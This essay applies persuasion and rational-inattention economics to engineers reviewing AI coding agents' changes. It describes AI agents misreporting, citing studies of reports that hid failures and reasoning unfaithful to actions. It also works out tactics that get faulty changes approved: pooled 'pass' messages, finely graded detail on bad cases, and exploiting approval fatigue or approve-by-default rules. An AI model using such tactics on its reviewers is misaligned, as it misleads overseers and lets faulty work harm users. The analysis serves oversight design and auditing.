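# How information overload and complexity can sway human reviewers of AI output

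## Reviewers, senders and the cost of attention

Companies that let AI systems do skilled work usually keep a person in charge of accepting the result. This is common in software, where companies use AI coding agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. Suppose an agent writes a change to a payments system, and an engineer has to decide whether the change goes live. The change touches thirty files and comes with a description, some test results and a log of everything the agent did. The engineer has perhaps twenty minutes and cannot read it all. She is the reviewer, and the sender is whoever writes or selects the material she reads, here the agent or the company that built it. How far can a sender change her decision, by accident or by design, through the amount and form of the material alone, if nothing in it is false?

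Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, argued in 1971 that information uses up its recipients' attention, so that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". The excess then came from photocopiers and broadcasting. Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) reprints long passages of his essay, and two of its less famous points apply closely to the engineer's position. The first is that most of the cost of information falls on the recipient, who spends hours reading a newspaper as well as paying for the subscription. The second is that adding a computer or office to an organisation reduces the demands on everyone else's attention only if it takes in more information than it puts out. A coding agent can easily fail that test, since it may produce in seconds an account of its work that takes the engineer half an hour to read.

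By 2026, people overseeing AI agents had much more to review than finished code. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists what they would have to follow: the agent's written reasoning, the tools it picks and the inputs it gives them, its plans, its exchanges with other modules, and its final output. This material is long and dense, arrives faster than a person can review it, and sits in separate components that can change or disappear. People respond by taking shortcuts. Users who face repeated approval prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve ("approval fatigue"). Experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct once it passes its unit tests, small automatic checks on single pieces of a program. The paper is a position paper that draws on other people's studies and developers'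 own accounts, so it is better evidence that these shortcuts exist than of how common they are.

Economists have mostly modelled persuasion and scarce attention separately. In models of Bayesian persuasion, a sender decides what a perfectly attentive reader will learn. Models of rational inattention let the reader decide what to take in, but leave out anyone trying to sway her.

### Persuading a reviewer who reads everything

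Suppose 40% of the agent's changes are sound and the rest contain a fault, and the reviewer knows this. She values approving a sound change and rejecting a faulty one equally, so she approves a change when she thinks it is at least 50% likely to be sound. The sender wants her to approve every change, whether or not it is sound. She rejects every change if she learns nothing more about them, and approves the sound 40% if she learns everything.

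The sender can do better than either by recommending every sound change and two thirds of the faulty ones, even when the reviewer knows this rule. Out of 100 changes, it recommends all 40 sound ones and 40 of the 60 faulty ones. A recommended change therefore has exactly a 0.5 probability of being sound, and she approves it. She rejects the other 20, which are certainly faulty. The approval rate is 80%, although she knows that most changes are faulty and that the sender designed the rule to win approvals. This example adapts one from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), in which a judge puts the chance of guilt at 0.3, but a prosecutor obtains a conviction 60% of the time by designing the investigation well.

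The trick works because Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on evidence, fixes only the average of her beliefs. A belief of 0.5 in 80% of cases and of 0 in the other 20% averages out at the 0.4 she began with, and the sender is free to choose any spread that does so. The best spread wastes nothing. When she rejects she is certain, because a sound change without a recommendation would be an approval thrown away. When she approves she is only just willing to, because any stronger case would use up sound changes that could have carried more faulty ones through. (Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she sides with the sender when exactly indifferent. Recommending slightly fewer faulty changes gives nearly the same result without that assumption.)

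As long as the reviewer's starting belief is below her threshold, the approval rate is her starting belief divided by her threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, she would approve 44% of changes, and only about 7% of the faulty ones could get through. With a threshold of 0.5, she decides correctly 60% of the time, the same as if she rejected everything unread, so the sender gets all the benefit of the recommendation. If the recommendation takes her any effort to read, she should therefore ignore it, and a sender facing such a reader has to offer more information, as *Persuasion with Rational Inattention* (Bloedel and Segal, 2019) finds.

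The argument depends heavily on commitment. The sender fixes its reporting rule before it knows whether the change is sound, the reviewer knows the rule, and the sender sticks to it. If the sender can't commit and has nothing to back up its word, the scheme fails, because an agent with a faulty change would rather recommend that one too. If it recommends everything, its recommendations carry no information, so the reviewer's belief stays at 0.4 and she rejects every change.

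Kamenica and Gentzkow give examples where the assumption is reasonable. US law obliges prosecutors to disclose evidence that favours the accused, and medical journals require researchers to register a trial before enrolling anyone. Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, adds school grades. The school may well know each student's ability before it grades, but the model still applies as long as employers know how the school turns ability into grades. The outcomes also stay the same if a sender can conceal results, provided that the reviewer knows which tests it ran and can verify what it reports. Titova argues that a sender can reach the commitment payoff with evidence alone. An experimental design that Frechette (2017) presented allows for partial commitment. The sender announces a rule, learns the truth and may then secretly revise the rule, and the message comes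 from the announced rule only with a set probability.

An AI system fits the commitment assumption in some respects. The same trained model writes recommendations for thousands of changes, and its developer can count how many recommended changes turn out to be faulty. A test suite that runs automatically and posts every result is also a form of commitment. But the engineer usually does not know the rule the model follows, and the developer may replace the model next month. Mitchell and colleagues also cite research in which agents broke the promise of honest reporting by writing reports that concealed failures or giving reasoning that did not reflect what drove their actions. Commitment is probably a fair description of a well-audited system in stable use, but a poor one of a new system that nobody has measured. Even without commitment, the 80% is still an upper limit, since Kamenica and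 Gentzkow prove that no other form of communication gains the sender more. However, that limit assumes a reviewer who reads and reasons perfectly.

### What attention costs

Kamenica, Kim and Zapechelnyuk (2021) call the assumption that receivers are fully rational Bayesians too demanding in several applications, including those involving voters and consumers. Rational inattention, which goes back to *Implications of rational inattention* (Sims, 2003), still treats the receiver as rational and all the information as available, but assumes that taking it in requires attention, in time or effort. The receiver chooses what to learn, and how precisely, by weighing the information's value for her decision against the attention it requires.

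The usual measure of how much she takes in is mutual information, the expected fall in her uncertainty, counted in bits. For a yes-or-no question where "yes" has probability p, her uncertainty is the entropy

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This equals 1 at p = 0.5 and 0 when she is certain, so fully settling a question with even odds takes 1 bit. Answering it with 75% accuracy takes only 0.19 bits. An accuracy of 90% takes about 0.53 bits, because about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, and 99% takes 0.92. Moving from 90% to 99% thus uses about twice as much attention as moving from a coin toss to 75%.

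*Rational Inattention* (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2021) sets out a benchmark model in which the reader maximises the expected value of her decision minus a fixed penalty for each bit of information she takes in. Suppose a right decision is worth 1 to the engineer, a wrong one is worth 0, and each bit subtracts 0.32. If sound and faulty changes are equally likely, she reads until she is about 90% sure that the change is sound or that it is faulty. If only 40% of changes are sound, she stops at the same two levels of confidence but more often concludes that the change is faulty. She approves about 37% of all changes. She lets through about 6% of the faulty ones and rejects about 16% of the sound ones, so her errors lean towards what she expected to find. If she starts out 90% confident that the change is sound, she approves it without reading anything.

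Maćkowiak and colleagues reach the same conclusion about an employer, who accepts or rejects a job applicant without looking if the employer's prior belief is strong enough. When the employer does look, mistakes mostly involve marginal candidates, and very bad hires are rare. This is reassuring for the engineer only if she has a fair idea of where the dangerous changes are. In this theory, wrong prior beliefs misdirect her attention as well as her final judgement.

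The mathematics of rational inattention is close to that of persuasion. In both cases, one plots a payoff against beliefs and looks for the best mixture of beliefs that averages to the starting belief. The resulting behaviour can still differ. *Revealed Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) constructs a pattern of choices that could result from a sender's persuasion but not from a reader's rational inattention.

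Scarce attention can be modelled with a cost per bit of information or, as in Sims's original version, with a capacity limit, a fixed ceiling on how much a person can take in. *Random Discrete Adjustment* (2017) presents the two as alternative readings of a single parameter, either a limit in bits per unit of time or a cost per bit that reflects the other uses of a manager's attention. The two models differ in how accuracy responds to the stakes. An engineer with a ceiling of 0.53 bits per change answers a yes-or-no question with even odds correctly 90% of the time, whether the change affects a button's colour or a money transfer. An engineer with a cost of 0.32 per bit reads more when the stakes double, and her accuracy rises from 90% to almost 99%. Bloedel and Segal show that a sender who shares the reader's aims can never do better than to disclose everything under a pure capacity limit,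 but that this is not generally true under a cost per bit. Real reviewers presumably face both constraints, because their working hours are limited and other work competes for their time.

Bits are an imperfect measure of either. Sims (2006), in *Rational Inattention*, notes that a clinical trial, a focus group and stepping outside to check for rain may each yield exactly one bit, but that it isn't useful to treat them as equal uses of a person's capacity. Whether the software change survives a week of real traffic is also one bit, and the engineer can't learn it by reading. Maćkowiak and colleagues acknowledge that the entropy measure doesn't distinguish between telling 49 balls from 51 and telling 10 from 90, though people in experiments find the first task much harder. The measure works best when a reader can ask exactly the question she needs answered, or when someone has laid out the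 material so that the important features stand out. The engineer's material comes from a sender, who may or may not have laid it out that way.

### Volume, length, complexity and salience

A sender can overload a reviewer in several independent ways. Volume is the number of items the reviewer gets, relevant or not. A change that arrives with 200 log files, one of which records the failure that matters, is high in volume even if each file is three lines long. Length is the number of words used for one item. A sender adds length by, for example, taking two pages to describe a fix that needs one sentence.

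Information overload and complexity may not strain people in the same way. In *The Economics of Attention*, Loewenstein and Wojtowicz (2023) describe a 1957 experiment in which listeners could follow only one of two passages played to different ears, but had little trouble with a single passage at double speed. They infer that, at least in hearing, the number of separate streams limits people more than the total rate of information. A reviewer can reread a page, so the result does not carry over directly to reading, but it is a good reason to distinguish overload from complexity.

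Complexity is anything that increases the effort needed to understand one report a little better. Five lines of code are complex if their correctness depends on which of two processes finishes first. The reviewer has only one short item to read, but each further bit of understanding takes a lot of effort.

Salience is how strongly an item draws attention, regardless of its importance. A red banner about a misspelt comment is more salient than a small grey note that the change deletes old backups. Loewenstein and Wojtowicz distinguish attention that a stimulus captures automatically from attention that people direct according to their goals and beliefs. Rational inattention is essentially a theory of goal-directed attention, so it explains little about why the red banner draws a reviewer's attention.

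### Two defaults

Each of these burdens affects the outcome differently depending on what the reviewer would do if she read nothing. She would reject a change by default if 40% of changes were sound, and approve it if 70% were. Company rules can also set the default. If changes go live after 24 hours unless somebody objects, the default is to approve, regardless of what anyone believes about the changes.

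Most results about overload depend on whether the reviewer approves or rejects by default, because this determines whether a sender wants her to read closely. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's courtroom, the prosecutor gains from persuasion only if the judge would not convict by default. Likewise, a sender who wants approval and faces a default to reject needs the engineer to read something and find it convincing. Under a default to approve, the sender already has what it wants, and anything that makes reading harder helps to keep it. The default can also shift without anyone deciding to change it. As agents improve and the share of sound changes rises past one half, a reviewer who used to reject unread changes begins to approve them. At an attention cost of 0.32 per bit, she stops reading altogether once nine changes in ten are sound, so the unsound one goes live too.

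## When a well-meaning sender should leave things out

Even a sender who wants the same thing as the engineer, for sound changes to go live and faulty ones to be rejected, can sometimes help her make better decisions by leaving something out. Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020) show in *Attention Management* that giving the reviewer everything, and letting her skip what she doesn't need, is reliably best only when her question has two possible answers.

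In this model, the sender first picks a rule for turning the truth into messages. The reviewer knows the rule and chooses how closely to read before she acts. She can take in the messages fully or blur some of them together, but she cannot learn more than they contain. Both value a good decision equally, but the reviewer also takes into account the effort of reading, which the sender ignores.

The sender never needs to include anything that the reviewer would skip. If the reviewer would not distinguish between two messages, the sender can merge them in advance without changing the reviewer's decision. The sender's problem is therefore to find the most useful set of messages that the reviewer would willingly read in full.

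### One issue

Under the theorem, full disclosure is best for every decision problem and every specification of preferences if and only if the environment has "one issue". This means that the unknown fact on which the right decision depends, called the state, has only two possible values. For example, whether a code change is sound or faulty is one issue. If the change could be sound, slow or insecure, the state has three possible values and there is more than one issue, even if the engineer still only approves or rejects the change.

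When there are only two possible states, the engineer's belief is a single number between 0 and 1. She reads until she is 90% sure either way, because further certainty isn't worth the effort to her. If a message would make her 95% sure, she reads it less carefully and stops at 90%. A selective report can make her stop earlier, say at 80%, but it can't push her past 90%. She therefore learns the most when the sender tells her everything.

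With three or more states, she also chooses what to learn about, and she may put her effort into a distinction that matters less to the sender. The sender can then redirect her effort by withholding information.

### Three states

*Optimal Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2020) works out the best policy for a case with three states. Its example is a student who must judge whether exam statements are true, false or uncertain, but the same mathematics fits an engineer who must adjust server capacity after a software change. Suppose the change is equally likely to raise the number of servers the company needs by 100, lower it by 100 or leave it unchanged. In units of 100 servers, the state θ is 1, −1 or 0. The engineer can choose any adjustment a between −1 and 1, and her loss is (a − θ)², so her best choice is her average estimate of θ.

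Her attention cost is κ, the price of attention, times the expected squared distance between her beliefs before and after reading:

κ × E[(change in P(−1))² + (change in P(0))² + (change in P(1))²]

Lipnowski and colleagues prove a simple test for whether she will read a set of messages in full, provided none of the messages is redundant. When the messages are ordered by the adjustments they lead to, the squared difference between the adjustments for each neighbouring pair must be at least κ times the squared distance between the two beliefs.

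Distinguishing a certain rise from a certain "no change" alters her adjustment by 1. The squared distance between the two beliefs is 2, so the distinction is worth her effort only if κ is at most 0.5. Distinguishing a certain rise from a certain fall alters her adjustment by 2, whose square is 4. The squared distance between the beliefs is still 2, so this distinction is worth her effort for κ up to 2.

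When κ is 0.7 and the sender discloses everything, the engineer no longer finds it worthwhile to learn whether the need for servers will change at all. She reads just enough to rule out either a fall or a rise, then adds 67 servers in the first case or removes 67 in the second. When the need doesn't change, she does one or the other at random. Her average loss is 0.22, compared with 0.67 if she read nothing.

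The sender does better by reporting about 14% of rises and 14% of falls as "no change", a policy that Lipnowski and colleagues call downplaying. A "no change" report is now correct only 79% of the time, which makes her shortcut riskier. If she treats some of those reports as possible rises, she will sometimes add servers when the need has fallen, an expensive mistake. This risk makes it just worthwhile for her to keep all three messages apart. She now errs only on the hidden rises and falls, which are 9% of all cases, so her average loss is 0.09.

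As attention takes more effort, the sender has to hide more. At κ = 0.86, downplaying hides a quarter of rises and falls, and the average loss is 0.17. The opposite policy, exaggerating, does equally well at this point. Under it, the sender never reports "no change" and calls all such cases rises. Reported falls are then always real, but only half of reported rises are, so the engineer responds to a reported rise by adding 50 servers. Downplaying produces errors of 100 servers in a sixth of cases, and exaggerating produces errors of 50 servers in two thirds of cases, so their average squared loss is the same. Above 0.86, downplaying would have to hide even more, while the same exaggerating policy holds her attention until κ reaches 1.5, so the best policy switches from downplaying to exaggerating.

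| Price of attention κ | Best policy | Average loss if told everything | Average loss under best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.5 | Tell everything | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | Report 14% of rises and falls as "no change" | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| 0.86 | Report 25% of them as "no change", or call every "no change" a rise | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| 1.5 | Call every "no change" a rise | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| 1.8 | Call 79% of "no change" cases rises and 21% falls | 0.22 | 0.21 |
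| above 2 | Nothing helps, because she doesn't read | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The gains are large in the middle of the range, but a sender needs to know κ quite accurately to get them, because downplaying leaves the engineer only just willing to read closely. If the sender assumes a κ of 0.7 and it is really 0.8, the engineer goes back to her shortcut, now with worse material, and her average loss is 0.33, compared with 0.22 under full disclosure. Overestimating κ is safer. A policy designed for 0.8 produces a loss of 0.14 for a reader whose κ is 0.7.

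### Simple messages for an approve-or-reject decision

Most reviewers approve or reject rather than set a number, and Bloedel and Segal find a similar advantage in simple messages for these decisions. In their model, the value of approving may be positive or negative, and each bit of information the reviewer takes in from the sender's message requires attention. Even a one-word message takes some attention, so she occasionally misreads it.

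Suppose that approving a change gains or loses either 2 or 6, with all four outcomes equally likely, and that each bit of attention reduces the engineer's payoff by 0.69. If the sender reports the exact value, she decides wrongly on 12% of the changes with 2 at stake and 0.2% of those with 6 at stake. Her mistakes lose an average of 0.13 per change. If the sender reports only "sound" or "faulty", she can't tell which changes have less at stake. The average stake is 4, so she reads every message fairly carefully and decides wrongly on 1.8% of the changes. Her average loss from mistakes falls to 0.07 per change, and her attention rises from 0.72 to 0.87 bits.

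Merging the messages has a drawback for anyone worried about rare disasters. It makes mistakes on the most important changes about seven times as common, because the engineer no longer knows which changes those are. The average improves only because she makes far fewer mistakes on the rest.

Bloedel and Segal (2021), in *Persuading a Rationally Inattentive Agent*, show that the best policy generally merges states with medium and high stakes and fully reveals those with low stakes. *Designing Disclosure for an Inattentive Audience*, Bloedel's plain-language account of the work, describes a sender who gives a definite recommendation when the right action is clear-cut and otherwise lets the reader learn for herself. An engineer would get "approve" or "reject" for the clear cases and full details for the close calls. Little depends on a close call, so merging close calls with the clear cases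 would lower the average stakes behind each message, and the engineer would read every message less carefully.

This also explains why Bloedel and Segal find that higher attention costs tend to call for more informative disclosure. If the cost per bit in the example doubles to 1.39, merging the messages raises the average loss from her mistakes from 0.41 to 0.48, so the sender should report exact values. In the server example, by contrast, a higher cost led the sender to hide more.

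The models differ in several ways, but Lipnowski and colleagues consider the most important difference to be what the receiver needs attention for. In Bloedel and Segal's model, she needs it to decipher what the sender has told her. In Lipnowski and colleagues' model, she needs it to learn about the state from the available data. A short written recommendation is closer to the first case, and a folder of test logs is closer to the second. A manager who knows only that the reviewers are tired therefore can't conclude from these models whether to give them more detail or less.

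### If reading time is fixed

All these arguments for withholding depend on each unit of attention taking effort. If the reviewer's only constraint is a fixed limit on attention, full disclosure is best because she can discard what she doesn't want, which Bloedel and Segal call "free disposal" of information. She could learn anything from the full material that she would learn from a selective report, within the same limit. Since attention below the limit takes her no effort, she and the sender want to use it in exactly the same way, and the sender has no reason to restrict her.

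In these models, a well-meaning sender should disclose everything if the reader has a fixed amount of time, say twenty minutes, and will use all of it. So a fixed time limit doesn't by itself justify a short report, though people often cite it as the reason for one. Withholding helps when the reader could spend longer but would rather not, because it leads her to put in more effort, as both examples showed.

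Free disposal is a strong assumption, however. It means the engineer can ignore 199 irrelevant log files without spending any time finding out that they are irrelevant. If she has to open a file to learn that she doesn't need it, full disclosure uses up part of her capacity and the proof no longer applies.

### Whose effort counts

Withholding improves the reviewer's decisions but never makes her better off once her effort is counted, because she could have reduced the full material to the selective report herself and chose not to. In the server example with κ = 0.7, downplaying reduces her average loss from 0.22 to 0.09 but raises her effort from 0.16 to 0.36, so the total of the two rises from 0.38 to 0.45. A sender that counted her effort in full would always disclose everything. Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2019) prove in the *Online Appendix for "Attention Management"* that a best policy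 also exists for a sender that counts part of her effort. How much such a sender withholds would depend on how much of her effort it counts.

Ignoring the reviewer's effort is reasonable when a mistake would harm other people. If a faulty change to a payments system leaves thousands of customers unable to pay, a few more minutes of an engineer's time hardly matter. Ignoring her effort is harder to defend over a whole working day, because other changes also need her attention. A sender that gets her to read its own change more closely may be taking that time from a more dangerous one. If every team designs its reports this way, they compete for the same hours, which a model of a single decision doesn't capture.

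Part of the reviewer's effort might also be discomfort at being informed at all. Lipnowski and Mathevet (2018) study a benevolent expert advising someone who dislikes information in itself but can use it, and find that the expert should simply recommend an action. That advice doesn't apply to Bloedel and Segal's reviewer, who sometimes ignores a bare recommendation because absorbing it takes attention.

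### Whether the cost formulas fit reading

Mutual information depends only on how likely each message is and how accurately the reader tells the messages apart, so it ignores wording. It treats a fault described in one sentence as requiring the same attention as the same fault described over three pages, which is clearly wrong for human readers. Bloedel and Segal recognise that the sender's "language" matters under other cost functions. Bloedel notes that the sender can then benefit from simplifying or complicating the presentation without altering the information, for instance by changing the colour or font of a product description. Their main results are therefore better guidance on which facts to merge than on how to write them up.

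The squared-distance cost is no more realistic. Lipnowski and colleagues chose it mainly because it makes the problem solvable, so the thresholds of 0.5 and 0.86 come from the formula, not from measurements of real readers. The result for two states is better supported, since both groups of economists reach it using different cost functions.

Less information can also help a reader who takes in information without effort but makes random errors, so the case for merging some messages doesn't depend entirely on rational inattention. *Less Rational, More Transparent* (2026) studies a reader who is more likely to choose wrongly when little is at stake. Suppose a single vague message covers all the bad changes and some of the good ones. Taking good changes out of that group and reporting them openly never harms her, however error-prone she is. But separating the bad changes from one another can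 harm her, because she will sometimes approve those that look only slightly bad.

### Who checks the sender

Even a sender with the right aims has to commit to a reporting rule in advance, because it will exaggerate if it can choose its words after seeing the change. Once the engineer has settled how closely to read, the sender will report a change worth 2 as a 6 to make sure she approves it. She expects this and discounts the figure. Bloedel and Segal show that without commitment the sender can convey at most whether approval is right or wrong. In the version of their example above where reading takes more effort, this would raise the average loss due to her mistakes from 0.41 to 0.48, even though she and the sender have the same goal.

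An outsider would also struggle to recognise a well-meaning sender from its reports. Under the best policy for κ = 0.7, 21% of "no change" reports are wrong by design. An auditor who compared the reports with later server use would find the same error rate from a careless sender, or from one hiding changes it wanted to get through. Wording the message as "probably no change" would make it honest, but the auditor would still need to know the rule and how the sender picked the cases to hide. A sender with opposed aims can also use detail to distract the reviewer, so neither a short report nor a long one is evidence of good intentions.

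In court, a judge rather than the parties decides which evidence the jury may see. Lipnowski and colleagues cite a 2012 paper by Lester, Persico and Visschers with examples in which excluding evidence reduces sentencing errors. A company could likewise have an independent team set the reporting rule and check it against complete records. But the team would have to keep those records from the engineer while she decides, because with full access she could return to the shortcut the rule was meant to prevent.

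## When a sender with its own aims gives more detail

The agent in the basic persuasion example wins approval for 80% of its changes only because reading its report takes the engineer no effort. When reading takes effort, a sender that wants approval whether or not the change is sound has to make its report worth reading, so it must reveal more of the truth than it otherwise would.

### A fixed cost of reading

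Suppose approving a sound change is worth 1 to the engineer, approving a faulty one is worth −1, and rejecting either is worth 0. As before, 40 changes in 100 are sound. Reading the report subtracts 0.1 from her result for each change, whatever the report contains.

The agent recommends all 40 sound changes and some of the 60 faulty ones. If the reviewer follows its advice, she gains 1 for each sound change and loses 1 for each faulty one. With 40 faulty changes on the list, as in the basic solution, she gains nothing. Her reading effort counts as a loss of 10 per 100 changes, so the agent can recommend at most 30 of the 60 faulty ones if her gain is to offset that loss. Approvals then fall from 80% to 70% of all changes, and faulty approvals from 40% to 30%.

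She now decides correctly 70% of the time instead of 60%, but her net gain is still zero because the improvement only just offsets the effort of reading. The benefit goes to the people who use the payments system. The more effort reading takes, the more detail the agent gives, until at an effort level of 0.4 it has to report the whole truth. Above 0.4, even a fully truthful report isn't worth reading, and she rejects everything.

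The example follows an argument in *Persuading an Inattentive and Privately Informed Receiver* (Dall'Ara, 2025). If the sender did not have to attract the reviewer's attention, it would choose the same report as when reading takes no effort. That report has no value to her, so she would not read it when reading does take effort. The sender therefore gives her just enough information to make reading worth the effort, so the report is more informative when reading takes more effort.

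### Noisy reading

When reading takes a fixed effort, the reviewer either reads the whole message or none of it. In Bloedel and Segal's model, she can also read more or less carefully. The sender commits to a rule that turns the state, here the value to the reviewer of approving the change, into a signal, perhaps with some randomness. Before the signal arrives, the reviewer chooses how accurately to read each possible signal. She then approves or rejects the change based on her perception of the signal, which may differ from what the sender sent.

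The sender's payoff can combine a reward for any approval with a share of the reviewer's payoff. A sender that receives only the share has the same aims as the reviewer. The concern here is a sender that receives only the reward for approval.

Her attention cost is proportional to the mutual information between the signal X and her perception M. This splits into two parts, where S is the state:

I(X; M) = I(S; M) + I(X; M | S)

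The first part is what she learns about the change itself. The second is the effort she spends tracking noise that the sender added. In the fixed-cost example, the agent recommends every sound change and a random half of the faulty ones. Reading those recommendations perfectly takes 0.88 bits per change, but only 0.28 bits concern whether the change is sound. The other 0.60 bits come from the agent's random choice of which faulty changes to recommend. So the randomness that helps the sender persuade her also makes its reports take more effort to read, relative to what they tell her about the change.

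Because the reviewer reads imperfectly, she approves any signal with a probability strictly between 0 and 1. That probability depends on both the signal and the agent's whole reporting rule. If the agent recommends more faulty changes, every recommendation becomes less valuable, and she reads all of them less carefully.

Bloedel and Segal find that, when a change can only be sound or faulty, this sender gives more information than it would if attention took no effort. The results below come from solving their model for the engineer's payoffs, with the fixed cost included for comparison.

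| Attention cost | Share of faulty changes recommended | Changes approved | Faulty changes approved, as a share of all changes | Engineer's net gain per change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 80% | 40% | 0 |
| 0.1 per report | 50% | 70% | 30% | 0 |
| 0.1 per bit | 39% | 56% | 21% | 0.08 |
| 0.32 per bit | 10% | 38% | 8% | 0.09 |

At 0.32 per bit, the agent can gain very little by persuasion. It wins approval for 38% of changes, compared with 37% if it told the truth.

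The last column is perhaps more surprising, because it shows that the engineer is better off when attention takes effort than when it is free. The agent has to offer her more if she may skim. If reading takes a fixed amount of effort, the agent can calculate exactly what a reading is worth to her and leave her with none of the benefit. If she can choose how carefully to read, the agent has to make each recommendation clearly worth distinguishing from a warning, so she keeps some of the benefit. But once the effort reaches about 1.7 per bit, she stops reading altogether.

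### Detail about the bad cases

With only two states, more information from the sender means fewer faulty approvals. This need not hold when faults vary in seriousness. Bloedel and Segal show that a sender with opposed aims may distract the reviewer with detailed information about the states in which the two disagree over what to do. If the sender wants every change approved, those are the states in which the change is faulty.

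Suppose the engineer gains 4 from approving a sound change, loses 2 from approving one with a minor fault and loses 6 from approving one with a serious fault. Each bit of attention she uses reduces her payoff by 0.69. Out of 100 changes, 40 are sound, 30 have minor faults and 30 have serious ones. Because of automatic tests, the agent must report truthfully whether a change is sound or faulty, but it can choose whether to say if a fault is minor or serious.

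If the agent reports only "faulty", she approves 1.2% of the faulty changes by mistake. If it grades every fault accurately, she approves 8.8% of those with minor faults and 0.2% of those with serious ones. Faulty approvals rise from 0.7% to 2.7% of all changes, and her average loss from them doubles, from 0.03 to 0.06 per change. The overall approval rate rises from 39.6% to 41.7%, and nearly all of the additional approvals are of faulty changes.

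The extra detail is true and relevant, but it makes the reviewer's decisions worse. When the agent reports only "faulty", misreading the message loses 4 on average, so she reads it carefully. Once the agent grades the faults, confusing a minor fault with a sound change loses only 2, so she puts less effort into telling them apart, and her attention falls from 0.84 to 0.78 bits per change. A sender that shares her aims uses the same effect in the opposite direction, merging messages so that she reads closely.

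This leaves the reviewer herself slightly better off, because the effort she saves matters a little more to her than the extra mistakes. As with the well-meaning sender, the reason to intervene is to protect the people affected by her mistakes.

Without the tests, the agent could get far more changes approved by reporting those with minor faults as sound. Approvals would rise to 61%, even though the reviewer would discount its reports. When the possible values form a continuous range, the agent does best by combining both tactics. It sends the same favourable message for every change above some threshold, including some that the reviewer would reject if she knew their true value, and reports the exact value of every change below it. If attention took no effort, the detail below the threshold would be pointless, because a reviewer who knew that a change was bad would always reject it. Bloedel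 gives the example of an online retailer that maximises its revenue by showing detailed product information, which makes shoppers more likely to buy low-quality goods by mistake.

This finding applies only to detail that distinguishes among bad cases, not to long reports in general. A page explaining why a good change is good would not help this sender. An auditor could look for reports in which problems are finely graded but all good changes get the same "pass". That pattern would not prove bad intent, because other senders have different reasons for reporting the same way.

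### Whether she reads, and what she then does

One such reason, in Dall'Ara's model, is that the sender knows neither the reviewer's standard for approving a change nor how burdensome she finds effort. Dall'Ara separates the extensive margin of persuasion, whether the reviewer attends to the report at all, from the intensive margin, what she does once she has. She chooses an effort level, which is the probability that she takes in the report. She understands the report perfectly if she takes it in, and otherwise acts on what she believed beforehand.

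Suppose each change has a quality score, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an engineer approves a change if its expected score is above her standard. The agent reports the exact score of every change below 0.6 and reports all the others as "passes". The average score of a pass is 0.8, so an engineer with a standard of 0.7 approves every pass. These include the changes between 0.6 and 0.7, which she would reject if she saw their scores.

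If the effort of reading counts as a loss of 0.02 per change, only engineers with standards between 0.2 and 0.75 read the report. More lenient engineers approve everything unread and stricter ones reject everything unread, because the report is unlikely to change their minds. Engineers with a standard near 0.5, the average score, gain the most from reading. If the agent raises its pass mark to 0.7, a pass indicates a higher score, so engineers with standards up to 0.78 start to read. The higher pass mark therefore gains the agent some readers, but engineers who were already reading approve fewer changes.

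Dall'Ara proves that a rule of this form, which reveals bad states and pools good ones, is optimal if the reviewers' standards are single-peaked, meaning that they cluster around one value and become rarer on either side. Below the peak, reporting scores separately helps the sender. If the sender described a 0.3 and a 0.5 only as "below standard", both would look like a 0.4. Reporting them separately loses approval for the 0.3 from engineers with standards between 0.3 and 0.4, but gains approval for the 0.5 from engineers with standards between 0.4 and 0.5, who are more numerous. Above the peak, the group with higher standards is the smaller one, so the sender prefers to pool the scores. Dall'Ara also shows that when reading takes a small amount of effort, the threshold is higher than it would be if reading took none, so the sender reveals more.

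The sender gains nothing by offering a menu of reports and letting each engineer pick the one that suits her standard, because a single report for everyone leads to the same reading and the same decisions. But this result assumes the sender has to rely on what reviewers choose to tell it. An AI system with a record of an engineer's past approvals could estimate her standard without asking, which would bring it closer to the case where the sender knows the minimum information it must give her.

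Some senders also profit from attention itself, as a state broadcaster does when it sells advertising. Dall'Ara finds that such a sender can do best by revealing the bad states, sending one message for all middling states, and sending another for all the best ones.

The models also differ in how they measure attention. In Dall'Ara's model, reading a report closely can take effort even if the report turns out to contain nothing. In Bloedel and Segal's, an empty report takes no effort to read because there is no information to absorb. Dall'Ara's assumption is more realistic for an engineer who has to open a long log file.

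### Reviewers who can investigate for themselves

So far the engineer has depended entirely on the sender, but she may also be able to run the code or ask a colleague. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Costly Information Acquisition*, Matysková (2018) considers a receiver who reads the sender's report without effort and can then buy more information at a cost per bit. The payoffs in the paper's simplest example are the same as the engineer's.

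The engineer investigates when the report leaves her unsure. If each bit costs her c, she approves without investigating only if her belief that the change is sound is at least

1 / (1 + 2^(−1/c))

This level is two thirds at a cost of 1 per bit and about 90% at 0.32. The agent's best policy is to bring her exactly to that level whenever it recommends a change, and to be completely honest about the changes it doesn't recommend. Approvals fall from 80% when she can't investigate to 60% at a cost of 1 per bit and about 45% at 0.32.

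She never investigates, because the sender loses nothing by telling her in advance whatever she would have found out. Matysková and Montes (2021), in a later version with the same title, describe the sender's problem as ordinary persuasion with the added constraint that the receiver never chooses to learn more. The threat of an investigation is enough to improve the report. A manager who saw that engineers never used their testing tools might cut funding for the tools, and the agent's recommendations would then get worse.

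The sender therefore has to put more information into its report when the report is harder to read, but can include less when independent checking is harder.

With two states and two actions, making investigation easier never leaves the receiver worse off, provided the sender benefits from persuasion however hard it is to investigate. Matysková shows that easier investigation can hurt the receiver when she has a third option. Suppose that only 10% of changes are sound, and the engineer can reject a change, release it fully or run a limited trial. She gains 0.9 from rejecting a faulty change, 1.5 from releasing a sound one, 0.7 from a trial of either, and nothing from rejecting a sound change or releasing a faulty one. The sender, something like a saboteur, gains 4 if she releases a faulty change, 0.9 if she runs a trial and nothing otherwise.

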